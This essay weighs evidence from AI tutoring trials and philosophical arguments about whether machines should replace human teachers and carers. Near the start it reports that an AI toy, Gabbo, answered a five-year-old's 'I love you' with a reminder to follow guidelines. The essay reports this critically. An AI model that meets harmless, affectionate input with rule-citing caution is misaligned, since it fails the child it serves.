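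The machines now on sale for nurseries talk more. *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, from the University of Cambridge, presents the first findings of a year-long project on toys that converse using generative AI. The researchers filmed 14 children at London children's centres playing with a soft toy called Gabbo, then interviewed each child and a parent. When a five-year-old said "I love you", Gabbo's reply began, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided." When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and said it was a happy little bot. When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject.

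Children still hugged and kissed the toy, and some told it they loved it. Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautions that this may only be imagination, and children hug teddy bears too. She worries that a child may confide in the toy instead of an adult and get no comfort from either.

The project involved one toy and a handful of children, had no comparison group and didn't measure learning. Mishearing a three-year-old is an engineering fault, and a better model could probably play along when a child gives it an imaginary present. Improving the toy still wouldn't show what a child learns about friendship from a companion that never needs anything from her.

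### Help that raises marks and lowers learning

Older children, unlike babies, can use a chatbot to avoid learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues showed this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), a study of nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. PsyPost reports that the trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute maths sessions. Some pupils practised with GPT-4 through an ordinary chat interface, others used a version with prompts the researchers had written to protect learning, and a third group had no AI.

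While they had the AI, pupils using the ordinary version got practice grades 48% higher than pupils without it, and those using the protected version got grades 127% higher. The researchers then took the AI away and tested everyone. Pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17% worse than pupils who had never had AI. The protected version largely removed this harm, but its users scored only about as well as pupils who had never had AI, despite their much higher practice grades.

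According to FutureEd, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on maths pupils, adds to growing evidence that students use AI to skip the mental effort that learning requires. Marks that pupils earn while using AI are therefore poor evidence of what they know, so a trial has to test them without it.

### Trials in which a machine replaced the teacher

Gregory Kestin, who teaches introductory physics at Harvard, tested an AI tutor against in-person classes in the autumn of 2023. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes the trial, which had fewer than 200 students. In one week, half of them went to class while the other half studied the same topic in their rooms with the tutor, and the next week they swapped. The topics were surface tension and fluid flow. In both, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in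 less time, and said they felt more engaged.

The class they skipped was a strong comparison, since Kestin's students solve problems together and get feedback as they go. But the tutor also depended heavily on people. Kestin and his colleagues gave it the correct solutions and the feedback they had planned for the class, told it to reveal one step at a time, and supervised the sessions over Zoom. Two lessons and a quick test can't show what students remembered months later, or whether they would have opened the tutor if nobody had been watching. Kestin doesn't think the result is an argument for replacing human contact, and he plans to keep teaching in person.

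The largest direct comparison is a newer study, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work for Handshake AI, used the company's own platform to recruit students, most of them aged 18 to 23, for one hour of tutoring towards the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. They randomly assigned each student to an expert human tutor on a video call, one of 13 AI tutors by text, or unrelated educational videos. Everyone took a test without help before and after the session. Filtering for quality left 2,383 participants.

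Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than students who watched the videos, or about one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. They improved by 0.58 points less than students with a human tutor, with a 90% interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. The researchers had decided to call the two kinds of tutor equivalent if the whole interval lay within about four points either way, which it did. They could not establish equivalence on the verbal half of the exam alone, where human tutors did better than the average AI tutor in all three areas.

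Northcutt and colleagues also report that the best AI tutor beat the human average in five of seven subject areas, though the best of 13 tutors in any one area will owe part of its lead to luck. The cost figures are harder to dismiss. One model matched the human tutors overall for about seven cents a session, while the market rate for a person is $75 an hour.

Research on surgical training shows a similar result on a small scale. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (2026) pools four studies with 268 participants. Experts rated the skills of trainees who practised simulated operations with an AI tutor slightly higher than those of trainees with an expert instructor, though the review rates this evidence as low certainty.

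The learners in all of these trials were adults who had agreed to work, and the trials screened out or supervised anyone likely to lose focus. *StudentBench*, for example, excluded sessions with low effort or frequent switching between browser tabs. This is a sensible way to measure teaching, but it leaves out the work a schoolteacher does to get a reluctant nine-year-old to start. Other trials don't compare AI tutors with teachers. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compares Medly, an AI tutor for science pupils in England, with revision that pupils organise themselves. Such a trial can show that Medly is useful, but not that it could take over a class.

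### Trials in which teachers stayed in charge

Most of the evidence on younger pupils comes from settings where an adult supervised the machine. Supervision was closest in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British maths platform, with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools. The pupils asked for help by text chat. Some chatted only with human tutors. For others, an AI drafted the replies and a human tutor approved or edited each one before the pupil saw it, according to Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring*.

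Pupils whose tutors corrected an AI's drafts solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils with human tutors alone. Some tutors said they had learned better ways to ask questions from the AI. The pupils may have gained from the AI's drafts, the tutors' corrections or both, and the trial's results don't show which. The trial was also small, and the organisations that ran it had made the tools.

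Teachers had a smaller role in a World Bank programme in Nigeria, which De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) evaluated in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*. At nine state schools in Benin City, first-year senior secondary pupils, about 15 years old, spent up to twelve 90-minute sessions after school learning English from Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. They worked in pairs at a shared computer. A teacher gave them an opening prompt, walked round to keep them on task and led a discussion at the end, but did not teach the lesson.

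The programme raised scores on the final assessment by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to lift a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile. Part of the assessment covered AI and digital skills, which pupils were bound to pick up from using the tool. The gain in English was 0.23 standard deviations, and it was 0.21 on the schools' own end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the programme had.

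This is a strong result for a free tool used for six weeks in schools with frequent power cuts. De Simone and colleagues equate the overall gain with one and a half to two years of ordinary schooling, though that figure is large partly because pupils there normally learn little in a year. The pupils were volunteers, and only 52% of those eligible had applied. The trial compared applicants who won a place with applicants who didn't, so the gain includes the effect of up to eighteen extra hours of supervised English as well as that of the chatbot. Gains were larger for girls, for pupils who were already doing well, and for those from better-off homes. A free tutor may therefore help poorer children without closing the gap between them and richer ones.

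The biggest trial so far is Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. It covered 7,200 students in 55 applied science and mathematics classes from spring 2025 to spring 2026. The researchers helped lecturers build whatever AI aid they thought would suit their own students. Some made tutors that answer questions with questions, and others made simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term. On exams without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision, students in the classes that started at once scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than those in the classes that waited. The likely range was wide, from 0.06 to 0.59.

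Li and colleagues compare this with a median gain of 0.10 for randomised trials in schools. They attribute their result to the lecturers' knowledge of their own classes, and contrast it with the harm that Bastani and colleagues found. The explanation is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because it didn't include classes with a standard tool. Better models may also explain the difference, since Bastani and colleagues' trial in Turkey used AI from 2023. However, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), which combines many smaller studies, found no reliable difference between the effects of older and newer versions of ChatGPT.

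The university trial is also one of the few to look beyond exam results. It found no detectable change in students' engagement or course ratings, with both estimates slightly below zero. A quarter of the lecturers noticed that students were using human help differently. One said that fewer students came to office hours or sent emails about logistics. Lecturers might welcome that, but students also get to know lecturers during office hours, and nobody measured the effect on those relationships.

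### Alpha School and its guides

Alpha School goes further than any of these trials, because its pupils get their academic lessons from software for years at a time. The school says its pupils' average results in winter 2025–26 were well beyond the 99th percentile of American norms on the MAP, a widely used test of progress in reading and maths. In *Alpha's Mid-Year Report Card*, an Alpha graduate who writes as Austin Scholar describes giving the school's MAP data to Gemini and Claude and asking them to compare it with the country's most elite private schools. Even if the scores are genuine, the chatbots' comparison is not independent evidence, because it relies on the school's own data.

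Growth is a fairer measure than level, because a school that admits strong pupils will have high scores however well it teaches. Five Twelve Thirteen's *Alpha School's Secret Sauce* took the winter maths figures at face value and calculated growth of about two and a half times the expected amount. But selection affects growth too. Meyer, in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, points out that the co-founder MacKenzie Price looks for "coachability" in applicants, which includes enthusiasm for the model and willingness to take feedback. A state school can't turn children away for lacking it. Another problem is that Alpha School's *Student Growth Summary Report* (2025) counts growth only for pupils with scores at both the start and the end of the year, so it leaves out a child who struggled and left in January.

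Alpha's model is best tested in schools where the company can't choose its pupils so freely, and the outside evidence from these is unfavourable. The Texas Tribune (2026) and the non-profit newsroom ProPublica examined Alpha's attempts to open charter schools, which are publicly funded but privately run. Price said in March that the company had applied in at least ten states and only Arizona had agreed. Alpha predicted in its Arizona application that 65% of pupils would be proficient in English and 60% in maths after a year. The preliminary state results were 28% and 10%.

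Alpha also supplied its platform to Texas Preparatory School, a charter school in Austin that was already failing. An Alpha leader told officials that 50% to 60% of pupils there now passed state exams. In the official results, the share of pupils who reached the lowest passing level rose from 19% to 21%, while the share working at their grade level fell from 10% to zero. Alpha told officials that mastery at its private campus in Brownsville, one of the poorest areas of Texas, had risen from 30% to 80% across year groups, but its published report shows this only for second graders.

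None of these figures proves that the software fails. It is hard to succeed at a school that is in its first year or about to close, and the newspaper had no comparison group of similar children elsewhere. Alpha also disputes reports in Wired and on CNN that Brownsville pupils fell behind or became anxious. Still, the company's large gains come from pupils it selected, and nobody outside has reproduced them with pupils it didn't select. A parent who moved his family to Austin to try the school, writing for Astral Codex Ten, called the public evidence thin both for and against it. An admissions lottery at an oversubscribed campus would settle much of this, because it would create two groups of equally keen families that differ only in whether their children got in.

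Alpha has kept its adults, and that matters more for the wider question than its test scores do. Its guides coax and encourage the children, which the trials with adult students could leave out. Alpha's results therefore come from software and people together and can't show what either would achieve alone.

### The outcomes nobody has measured

These trials test students' knowledge and skills. A teacher also passes on norms, gives children a sense of belonging and helps them form an identity, and the trials measure none of these. University students' ratings of a course come closest, but those students are adults rating something they may never think about again. The trials therefore don't show whether teachers or machines do better on these outcomes.

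A study that could measure them would have to start with young children and run for years. Suppose a region had forty primary schools with more applicants than places. A lottery could decide whether a child went to a school with human teachers, a school where teachers used AI tutors as they saw fit, or a school like Alpha, where software gives the lessons and adult guides do everything else. A fourth kind of school, where adults only kept children safe, would show how much of the effect comes from the guides, though few parents would accept it for a five-year-old.

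Researchers could then test norms by observing what children do when they think no adult is looking, for example whether they share tokens with an unseen classmate or report that a machine has given them too many. Because belonging depends on other people, researchers could ask each child which classmates she plays with and would ask for help, and count how often the others name her. For identity, they could ask children whom they want to be like and what they imagine becoming, and ask again at eighteen. They could also record each child talking with a grandparent and count the phrases she takes from her family and from the tutor, much as the robot study did.

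The study would have to compare schools as well as children. If the same tutor makes children in different places more alike, every child in a given school might look normal, and the loss would show up only as smaller differences between the stories children tell in one town and the next.

Even a well-run trial would probably understate the effects of automating teaching everywhere. Children at the software schools would still have parents, neighbours and playmates who had been taught by people, and would learn from them much of what the software left out. After a generation of machine teaching, children could learn less of this from the people around them, but a trial of a few years can't reproduce that change. The software would also change every few months, so the final results would apply to a tutor that no longer existed.

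Adding such questions to trials that are already running would be a cheaper start. Li and colleagues had records from 55 classes and a survey that 2,019 students answered. They could have added a few questions at very little cost, asking students whether they had made friends on the course and whether any lecturer had changed what they hoped to become.

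## The argument that teaching should be done by people

Suppose the forty-school lottery went ahead, and the children with machine teachers turned out the same as the others on everything the researchers measured, including friendships. Some parents would still object. A few might say that the machine hadn't really taught anyone, which would be hard to defend after such a result. The rest would have to argue that a machine shouldn't teach even if it can.

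### "Cannot" and "should not"

Writers on education often claim both that AI can't replace teachers and that it shouldn't. In Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Claims That 'AI Can Replace Teachers' Betray a Very Poor Understanding*, Neil Selwyn, an education researcher at Monash University in Australia, describes teaching as full of emotional work, tacit knowledge and improvisation. He reports that nearly every high-school teacher in one of his studies found the idea of replacement preposterous. Teachers know what their job involves, but that doesn't let them predict what software will do in five years. Selwyn ends by urging them to explain why teachers "cannot (and should not)" give way to AI, but better software could disprove the first claim without affecting the second.

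Han (2026), in *Why teaching resists automation in an AI-inundated era*, gives a more careful version of the argument that machines cannot teach. Han argues that teaching cannot be divided into separate tasks. Feedback that fits the marking scheme can still fail a pupil whose confidence is low that day, and what a teacher learns from marking shapes her next explanation. Han also cites research in which language models used as markers undervalued work that relied on reasonable inference and rewarded tidy but shallow work. Han concludes that there is a "natural ceiling" on how much of the job can be mechanised, because nobody will ever fully model a learner's mind.

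This is a good reason not to have machines give the feedback while people do the rest of the teaching, but a weaker reason to think that a machine would fail if it did the whole job and remembered each child's bad days. Human teachers also manage without a complete model of a learner's mind. The marking research describes particular models, so it will become outdated. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes concludes that there may be many reasons to want human teachers, but that machines being unable to replace them isn't one.

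The economist Daniel Susskind explains why claims that a task needs judgment or empathy keep failing. People who make them are often describing how humans have always done the task, and a machine may get the same result another way. Economists once thought medical diagnosis was safe from automation because doctors couldn't put their judgment into rules. Software now diagnoses some conditions by comparing a patient's photograph with thousands of similar ones. Maths tutoring software might likewise spot a misunderstanding by comparing a child's mistakes with a million other children's, without any experience of confusion.

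Selwyn has made the better argument in his book on the subject, which Longman (2019) calls measured in *Should Robots Replace Teachers?, by Neil Selwyn*. In *Bullshit universities*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025), two philosophers at Monash, credit the book with accepting that computers could replace teachers and then arguing that they ought not to.

In a preamble added in July 2026 to *A principled way to think about AI in education*, Finkelstein (2025) asks which skills and practices people would have to keep in order to keep their humanity if computers and robots could do everything as well as people or better. His answer is discernment, empathy and a sense of self. These are things students should learn, so his answer leaves open who should teach them.

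### Susskind's preference limits and moral limits

Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines did every useful task more productively than people. One answer is work in which people keep a comparative advantage, though this doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage. The other two depend on process value, meaning that people care how a task is done as well as what it produces. There is a preference limit on automation where people would rather have a human do the task, and a moral limit where they think a human ought to do it.

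He gives three kinds of reason for the preference. Some are aesthetic, as when visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire both the ceiling and the fact that a man painted it. Others concern achievement, as in chess. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov wondered whether anyone would still play. He put his hopes in teams of one human and one computer, but by 2017 it was no longer clear that the human added anything. Chess between people nevertheless became more popular than ever, because people enjoy watching other people push their limits.

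Susskind's last kind of reason is empathy, which he divides into understanding what another person feels and feeling it with them. Machines are already good at understanding feelings, in many cases better than people. They have made no progress on sharing them, and he expects none unless someone builds an AI that is in some sense conscious. If a person wants someone to share their feeling, a machine can't do it. He suggests this may matter when a teacher helps a difficult pupil with their behaviour.

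The aesthetic and achievement reasons don't apply well to schools. Spectators choose what to watch and pay for it themselves, while a nine-year-old has to attend whatever school adults have chosen. Empathy is a better reason to want human teachers. If a boy's grandfather died last week, understanding his grief is enough to postpone his spelling test, but he may also want to talk to someone who has lost a person she loved. That is a reason for the school to have such a person there, but a much weaker reason for her to teach him fractions. A tired teacher with thirty pupils may also have no empathy left to give.

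Defenders of the moral limit give different reasons for it. Some follow Kant in holding that only rational beings can make moral judgments and that machines merely copy them. Others hold that only a human can answer for a decision. The philosopher John Tasioulas points to solidarity between a human judge and the defendant. Susskind mentions the human teacher alongside the judge and the soldier with a finger on the trigger. The solidarity argument is most plausible when a teacher punishes a pupil, because a human teacher was once a child who could have been punished in the same way.

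Susskind treats aligning general AI with human values as a separate moral task that people think humans should do. In education, the equivalent task is deciding what an AI tutor teaches, and people could keep that job without giving any lessons.

### The argument in numbered steps

Neither limit mentions culture, but cultural reproduction could give both of them a basis. In its plainest form the argument runs like this:

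1. A culture is held by its members. It exists in what living people know, do and expect of one another, so a complete record of it is not yet a culture.
2. To inherit a culture is to be admitted to it by someone who already holds it.
3. A machine is not a member of any human culture.
4. So a child whose only teachers are machines does not inherit a culture from them, even if her test results equal those of a child with human teachers.
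5. What she loses is worth more than whatever machine teaching gives her in exchange.
6. So people should do the teaching.

The first four steps are about what happens to the child, and the fifth is about how much it matters. If machines and people teach equally well, the fifth step is easy, because any loss from machine teaching is enough to favour people. If machines teach better, the fifth step also has to show that the loss outweighs the better teaching.

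Finkelstein's account of learning is close to the first two steps. Drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, he describes learning as socialising people into cultural systems, either directly through other people or indirectly through tools. The indirect route raises a problem for the second step. If a member of a culture can bring a child into it through a book she wrote, perhaps the people who built an automated tutor can do the same through the tutor.

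### Two imaginary teachers

A hypothetical primary school teacher, Mrs Adler, is a machine that everyone takes for a woman in her forties. An equally good machine teaches in the next classroom, and everyone knows it is a machine. AI is already close to imitating part of what Mrs Adler does. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), a study of Google's Gemini models, one of the teachers and experts who tried the tutor called it "scarily human." The paper still holds that AI should support human teachers, who can show curiosity and admit ignorance "by virtue of being human". But Mrs Adler would admit ignorance too, and her pupils could not tell her apart from a human teacher when she did.

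Neither machine does much to weaken the first premise. If everyone in the town died and Mrs Adler went on teaching its history to empty desks, most people would say the town's culture was gone, as Cornish was when only manuscripts were left. But the premise is close to a definition, and someone who thinks machines can hold part of a culture will reject it.

Mrs Adler is a bigger problem for the second premise. A girl spends six years in her class, grows up in the town, tells its jokes, sings at its funerals and knows which families don't speak. At thirty she learns the truth about her teacher. It would be odd to tell her that she had never inherited the culture, since other people admitted her to it, as they did the Stockholm boy with the foreign nanny. The premise seems true if it means that some member of the culture has to admit the child, but false if that member has to be her teacher.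 On the first reading, a human teacher is essential only for children whom nobody else admits, perhaps including a child new to the country whose parents know hardly anyone.

A teacher that pupils know is a machine may be better for membership than Mrs Adler is. Because they can see that it isn't one of them, they have a reason to look for acceptance elsewhere, whereas Mrs Adler's pupils think they already have it.

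Whether a machine can be a member of a community depends on what membership is. If it means that the other members count you as one of them, Mrs Adler is a member until someone discovers that she is a machine. Consider a foreign spy who has lived in the town for thirty years under a false name, teaching at the school and going to his neighbours' funerals. If he were exposed, many people would be furious with him but would still say he had become one of them. He had to live among his former pupils as adults, and he could be ashamed of how he had treated them. If Mrs Adler is not a member, it is probably because she can't feel shame and has nothing at stake. That could change, but greater intelligence would not be enough, because the machine would have to be conscious.

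A machine that children know is a machine raises a different worry. Young children already tell talking toys that they love them, and a generation that grew up with the machine might come to count it as a member of their community. They would be right if being a member only means being counted as one. Their grandparents might see this as exactly the loss that defenders of the argument fear.

Comparing the two cases helps to show whether anything is missing when results are equal. Mrs Adler's pupil would probably feel cheated at thirty, but she might only resent the lie. In the next classroom nobody has lied. When the machine there tells a boy that his poem is the best he has written, he can believe the judgment is accurate, but he has no reason to believe anyone was pleased. If that bothers him, the human presence mattered for its own sake. If it doesn't, the fourth step describes a loss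 that only adults notice, and children who have never had a human teacher may mind less than adults expect.

### Arendt on answering for the world

Mrs Adler's most serious shortcoming may be that she can't take responsibility for anything. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1954), in *The Crisis in Education*, explains why that would matter. Education exists, Arendt argues, because people are born into a world that is older than they are. A teacher is qualified if she knows this world and can instruct others about it, but "the highest possible qualification can never by itself beget authority". Her authority comes from taking responsibility for the world, even though she didn't make it and may wish it were different. When she tells a child, "This is our world," she speaks as if she represented all adults.

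This describes a perfect machine tutor well, since it would have every qualification but no authority in Arendt's sense. It also supports the second premise better than the idea of admission does. A fifteen-year-old who asks why the river is filthy can be angry with a teacher, whose generation let it happen, but there is no point in being angry with the tutor. Arendt was attacking adults who refused this responsibility and in effect told their children that the adults were innocent and washed their hands of them. Parents who left machines to introduce their children to the world entirely would be doing much the same.

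But adults can answer for the world without teaching fractions, and Arendt says one can easily teach without educating. A school could therefore have the machine teach and adults educate. However, she thinks education without teaching is empty and soon turns into moral rhetoric, which may be a risk for Alpha's guides. She also warns that children left to govern themselves come under the tyranny of their own group, which is harsher than any teacher. That counts against a classroom with a machine and no adult.

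Other parts of the essay are a problem for defenders of human teachers. Arendt thought the most legitimate source of a teacher's authority was that she knew more and could do more than her pupils, and she deplored teachers whose knowledge was only an hour ahead of the class. If every pupil has an AI tutor that knows far more than the teacher, the teacher is in a similar position.

Arendt also says that adults are responsible for both the child's development and the continuance of the world, and that these responsibilities may conflict. They conflict when a child would learn more from a machine, and she gives no rule for settling this. Kloeg and Noordegraaf-Eelens, who set out to extend and reform her position, describe educational responsibility as finding a way between conflicting commitments, which is realistic but doesn't settle the conflict either.

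Finally, Arendt wanted schools to teach the old world so that the young could renew it. She thought that adults who decide in advance what the new world will look like take away the young's chance to make it. Her argument therefore doesn't support a group that keeps human teachers so that its children will turn out like their parents.

### Scheffler on reasons from tradition

Some people on the school board might say that the town has always taught its own children. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler takes reasons of this kind seriously in his essay "The Normativity of Tradition", which God and the Good Life's *Scheffler* reprints in long excerpts. He begins with a dilemma. If the mere fact that people did something in the past were a reason to do it again, there would be a reason to repeat everything anyone ever did. If the reason is instead that the tradition serves some value, then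 the value is the reason and the tradition adds nothing to it.

Scheffler lists seven ways in which a tradition can give people reasons to follow it. It coordinates them, saves them from deliberating each time, stores experience, shows how to apply values in practice, and can be valuable in itself, as a cathedral is. People may also follow it out of loyalty to particular people who cared about it, or out of integrity, because they have come to stand for the same values. A machine could provide most of the first four, since it can keep the calendar and remember what worked. But a woman who teaches her nephew to knit because her grandmother taught her is being loyal to her grandmother in a way that a machine teaching the same patterns would not be.

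Scheffler says that we are all "homeless in time" because nobody can settle in a moment and return to it at will. Routines and traditions partly make up for this. Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, develops the idea of a custodial chain, in which each person preserves what the last one valued. Someone in such a chain can expect what she cares about to outlive her. If machines did all the teaching, adults could still expect what they care about to survive, but they would play a smaller part in preserving it.

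Kumar objects that Scheffler explains why people value tradition without showing that it is rational to value it for its own sake. Scheffler deliberately set that question aside. Most of the benefits Scheffler lists look like means to something else, such as good judgment or peace of mind. Families also link generations, and a painter may find her forebears in a culture she wasn't born into.

Another problem with Scheffler's account is that it gives adults a stronger reason to teach than it gives children to learn from them. Loyalty gives the aunt a reason to teach, but it gives her nephew a reason to learn from her only if he already cares about the tradition, and her teaching is supposed to make him care.

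### Sparrow and Flenady on role models and recognition

Sparrow and Flenady base their case on what students gain from human teachers. They write about universities but expect it to apply to schools too. They argue that a good teacher shows students what it is like to care about a subject and live by its standards, so that students can imagine becoming historians or engineers. Even a bad teacher shows them what it looks like to fall short of those standards. Sparrow and Flenady think a machine can't set this kind of example, because the problems it has to overcome to do mathematics aren't the ones a student faces.

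They also argue that a machine can't tell anyone anything, because telling is an act for which the speaker is responsible and machines, in their view, aren't moral agents. If a machine has been reliable, its output is evidence, as wet umbrellas are evidence of rain. One objection is that students learn from books, which don't act either. They answer that a book has an author who chose the words and stands behind them, whereas the designers of an AI may never see what it writes.

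On this argument, students also gain recognition, an idea taken from Hegel. When a teacher takes a student's argument seriously enough to dispute it, the student learns that others owe her reasons. Selwyn makes a related point in *Six reasons AI technology will never take over from human teachers* (Monash Lens, 2018). Following the education philosopher Gert Biesta, he writes that being addressed by another person draws us out of ourselves and makes us work at understanding.

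The point about responsibility is strongest where a student has to take something on trust, such as a historical claim she can't check. It is weaker in arithmetic, where she can see that the answer is right. Role models don't need to give many of the lessons. A pupil probably needs to meet a few people who love physics, and an hour a week with one of them might do more good than five with someone who is bored by it. Classmates also give recognition, and a class taught by a machine still has them. Sparrow and Flenady admit that they are comparing AI with an education that most Australian universities haven't offered for years, if they ever did. They choose to be optimistic about what societies could achieve by investing in teachers.

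### The posthumanist thesis

Narodowski rejects the premise that all these arguments share. He considers teaching an evolved skill that humans have been moving out of the body for millennia, first into writing, then into print and then into the school, which he describes as an early partial automation of teaching. He therefore sees the human teacher as a temporary arrangement. He attributes resistance to replacing teachers to symbolic attachment and professional identity, and expects people and machines to produce knowledge, affection and agency together.

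This is a strong objection to the claim that machines cannot teach, but a much weaker one to the claim that they should not. Narodowski says he isn't addressing whether they should. Calling an attachment symbolic is also a weak criticism when the subject is culture, which consists largely of symbolic attachments. For example, a town has no practical need for its own songs, but that isn't a reason to stop singing them.

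His thesis is a bigger problem for the third premise. If teaching has always been a mixture of people and tools, nobody can say exactly where membership stops, and a defender of human teachers has to explain why the blackboard was harmless but an automated tutor isn't. The best available answer is probably Arendt's, that the teacher was responsible for what was on the blackboard.

Narodowski also expects automation to happen whatever anyone thinks of it, because capitalism replaces labour wherever a machine is more efficient. Sparrow and Flenady deplore the outcome but make a similar prediction, and they regard AI "helpers" for teachers as a Trojan Horse. The pressure they describe comes from budgets, so in an economy without material need a school board could more easily keep a teacher for reasons other than efficiency.

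### Making children pay for adults' purposes

Keeping a human teacher is a good deal harder to defend if the machine teaches much better. The children in her class would then know less than they could have known, partly so that she can have a vocation and the town can feel continuous with its past. They didn't agree to this, and most of them can't leave. A chess fan who prefers human players lives with the consequences of that preference himself, whereas adults who prefer human teachers impose the consequences on children. Some defenders of the moral limit appeal to Kant, and this objection rests on his principle that nobody should treat another person merely as a means.

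The defenders can reply that human teaching is for the child's sake, because it gives her membership. This is the right kind of reply, but the argument then depends on whether she would really lose membership without human teachers. The case of the girl in Mrs Adler's class suggests that the loss is often small when other people in the town do their part. Any remaining reasons, such as the teacher's need for purpose, can't justify the arrangement to the child, who could reasonably tell the adults to find their purpose somewhere else.

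Adults do put children at some disadvantage for the sake of a group. Families raise children in a small language when a larger one would be more useful, and few people think that wrong if the child also learns the larger one. This is acceptable because the disadvantage is modest and the child, once grown, can usually see the reason for it. A school board could apply the same test by asking whether a former pupil, told at thirty how much more she would have learned from a machine, would still be glad she had a human teacher.

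If everyone had enough to live on, a child who learned less would not risk poverty, so the most familiar reason for worrying about lost learning would disappear. She would still miss things she could have understood and enjoyed, and she might be less able to judge what the machines' owners tell her. Today the risk of poverty is real, so the objection has its full force. Sparrow and Flenady concede that it is hard to decide whether to offer poor people an inferior education by AI when they would otherwise get none. If the machine were better than the teachers available to them, withholding it would be very hard to defend.

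### How much better a machine would have to be

Susskind thinks both of his limits have the same weak point, because hardly anyone prefers a human process to a machine's no matter how much better the machine's results are. He doubts that people will always insist on a human doctor however good the software becomes. Tastes may even reverse. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in 1979 that a program could produce great music only if it had known loneliness and grief. Susskind suggests that listeners may one day marvel at a machine that can draw on all human experience, which no single composer could. Pupils might come to feel the same about a tutor that had read everything, and find a human teacher rather limited.

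A moral limit on automation is also vulnerable to better machines if it rests partly on results. Some people say, for example, that humans must decide because they can explain their decisions. But a doctor pressed for reasons soon falls back on intuition, as does a teacher defending a grade, and a machine may come to give better explanations. Susskind concludes that only a pure process view can withstand unlimited improvement in machines' results. On that view, a human ought to do the task however much worse the human's results are. He expects AGI to test the people who hold this view.

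The reasoning is easy to put in symbols. Let *h* be the value of what children learn from people, *m* the value of what they learn from machines, and *p* the process value of having a person teach them, all in the same units. Keeping the person is right when

*p* > *m* − *h*

If *m* can grow without limit, it will eventually exceed any finite *p*. To rule this out, *p* would have to be infinite, which would mean keeping the human teacher even if her pupils never learned to read. I don't think many defenders of human teaching would accept this once they pictured the children.

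But *m* may not be able to grow forever. Once a child can read any book with ease, a better reading teacher can add little. If learning has a ceiling *M*, then any *p* larger than *M* − *h* will always exceed *m* − *h*, however good the machines become. This is a gap in Susskind's argument as it applies to primary schools, where much of the teaching aims at skills that nearly everyone can master. The objection is weaker for advanced subjects, where nobody has come near a ceiling. Brain editing of the kind Bostrom imagines might remove the ceiling.

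### A learning loss against a loss of membership

Suppose a town runs its primary schools in three ways (all figures here are invented). At age eleven, children taught entirely by machines are one year ahead of children taught entirely by people. The town measures membership crudely, by counting the children who can name an adult outside the family to whom they would take a serious problem. With human teachers, 90 in 100 can, compared with 70 in 100 with machines. In a mixed school, machines teach reading and maths and a person teaches everything else. Its pupils get most of the academic lead and keep most of the adults they would turn to.

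Let *v* be the number of years of learning that it would be worth giving up for one child to have such an adult.

| School | Average lead at eleven | Children in 100 with such an adult | Value per 100 children |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 0 years | 90 | 90*v* |
| Mixed | 0.8 years | 86 | 80 + 86*v* |
| All machine | 1 year | 70 | 100 + 70*v* |

Between the two extremes, the human school is the better choice if 20*v* is more than 100, which means *v* is more than 5. The town would have to think it worth putting five children a year behind so that a sixth child had someone to turn to. Reasonable people would disagree about that.

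The mixed school beats the machine school once *v* passes 1.25, and the human school beats the mixed one only if *v* is more than 20, which is longer than anyone spends at school. So the mixed school is best for nearly every value the town is likely to choose. This result assumes that the first few hours with a person strengthen the bond most and that the machine's advantage is mainly in reading and maths. If the bond formed only when one adult taught the class all day, the mixed school would lose its advantage.

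If the machines improve until their pupils are three years ahead and the mixed school's pupils are 2.4 years ahead, the human school would need a *v* above 15 to beat the machine school and above 60 to beat the mixed one. The mixed school would beat the machine school at any *v* above 3.75. As machine teaching improves, the all-human school therefore stops being the best option long before the mixed school does.

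Someone who holds a pure process view will refuse to do this calculation, because it treats membership as one more outcome to trade. Others will say that having an adult to confide in is too crude a stand-in for belonging to a culture. The figures also assume that only schools provide such adults. If a football club gave ten more of the machine-taught children a coach they trusted, and made no difference at the other schools, *v* would have to be about 3.3, rather than 1.25, for the mixed school to be the better choice.

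## Childcare and the machine that would be a better parent

The imagined town's mixed school did so well because children could learn to read from a machine and find an adult to confide in elsewhere. Children keep the ability to read whoever taught them. A baby's care is much harder to divide like that, because part of what a small child gets from care is the tie to the person who gives it. When a father gets up at three in the morning, warms a bottle and holds his daughter until she stops crying, she gets milk and comfort. Over a few hundred such nights she also comes to expect that he will be there, and she can't get that expectation separately from his care.

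If a machine can't form such a tie, the case against machine childcare is stronger than the case against machine teaching. If it can, parents could lose something that matters more to most of them than their jobs.

### The perfect parent substitute

Bostrom takes up the second possibility in *Deep Utopia*. In passages quoted in Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, he supposes that a superintelligent AI could build a "perfect parent substitute". You would then be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* paraphrases the idea as a substitute "flawed in all the right ways". For example, if children benefit from seeing an adult lose her temper and apologise, the machine would do that too, about as often as was good for them.

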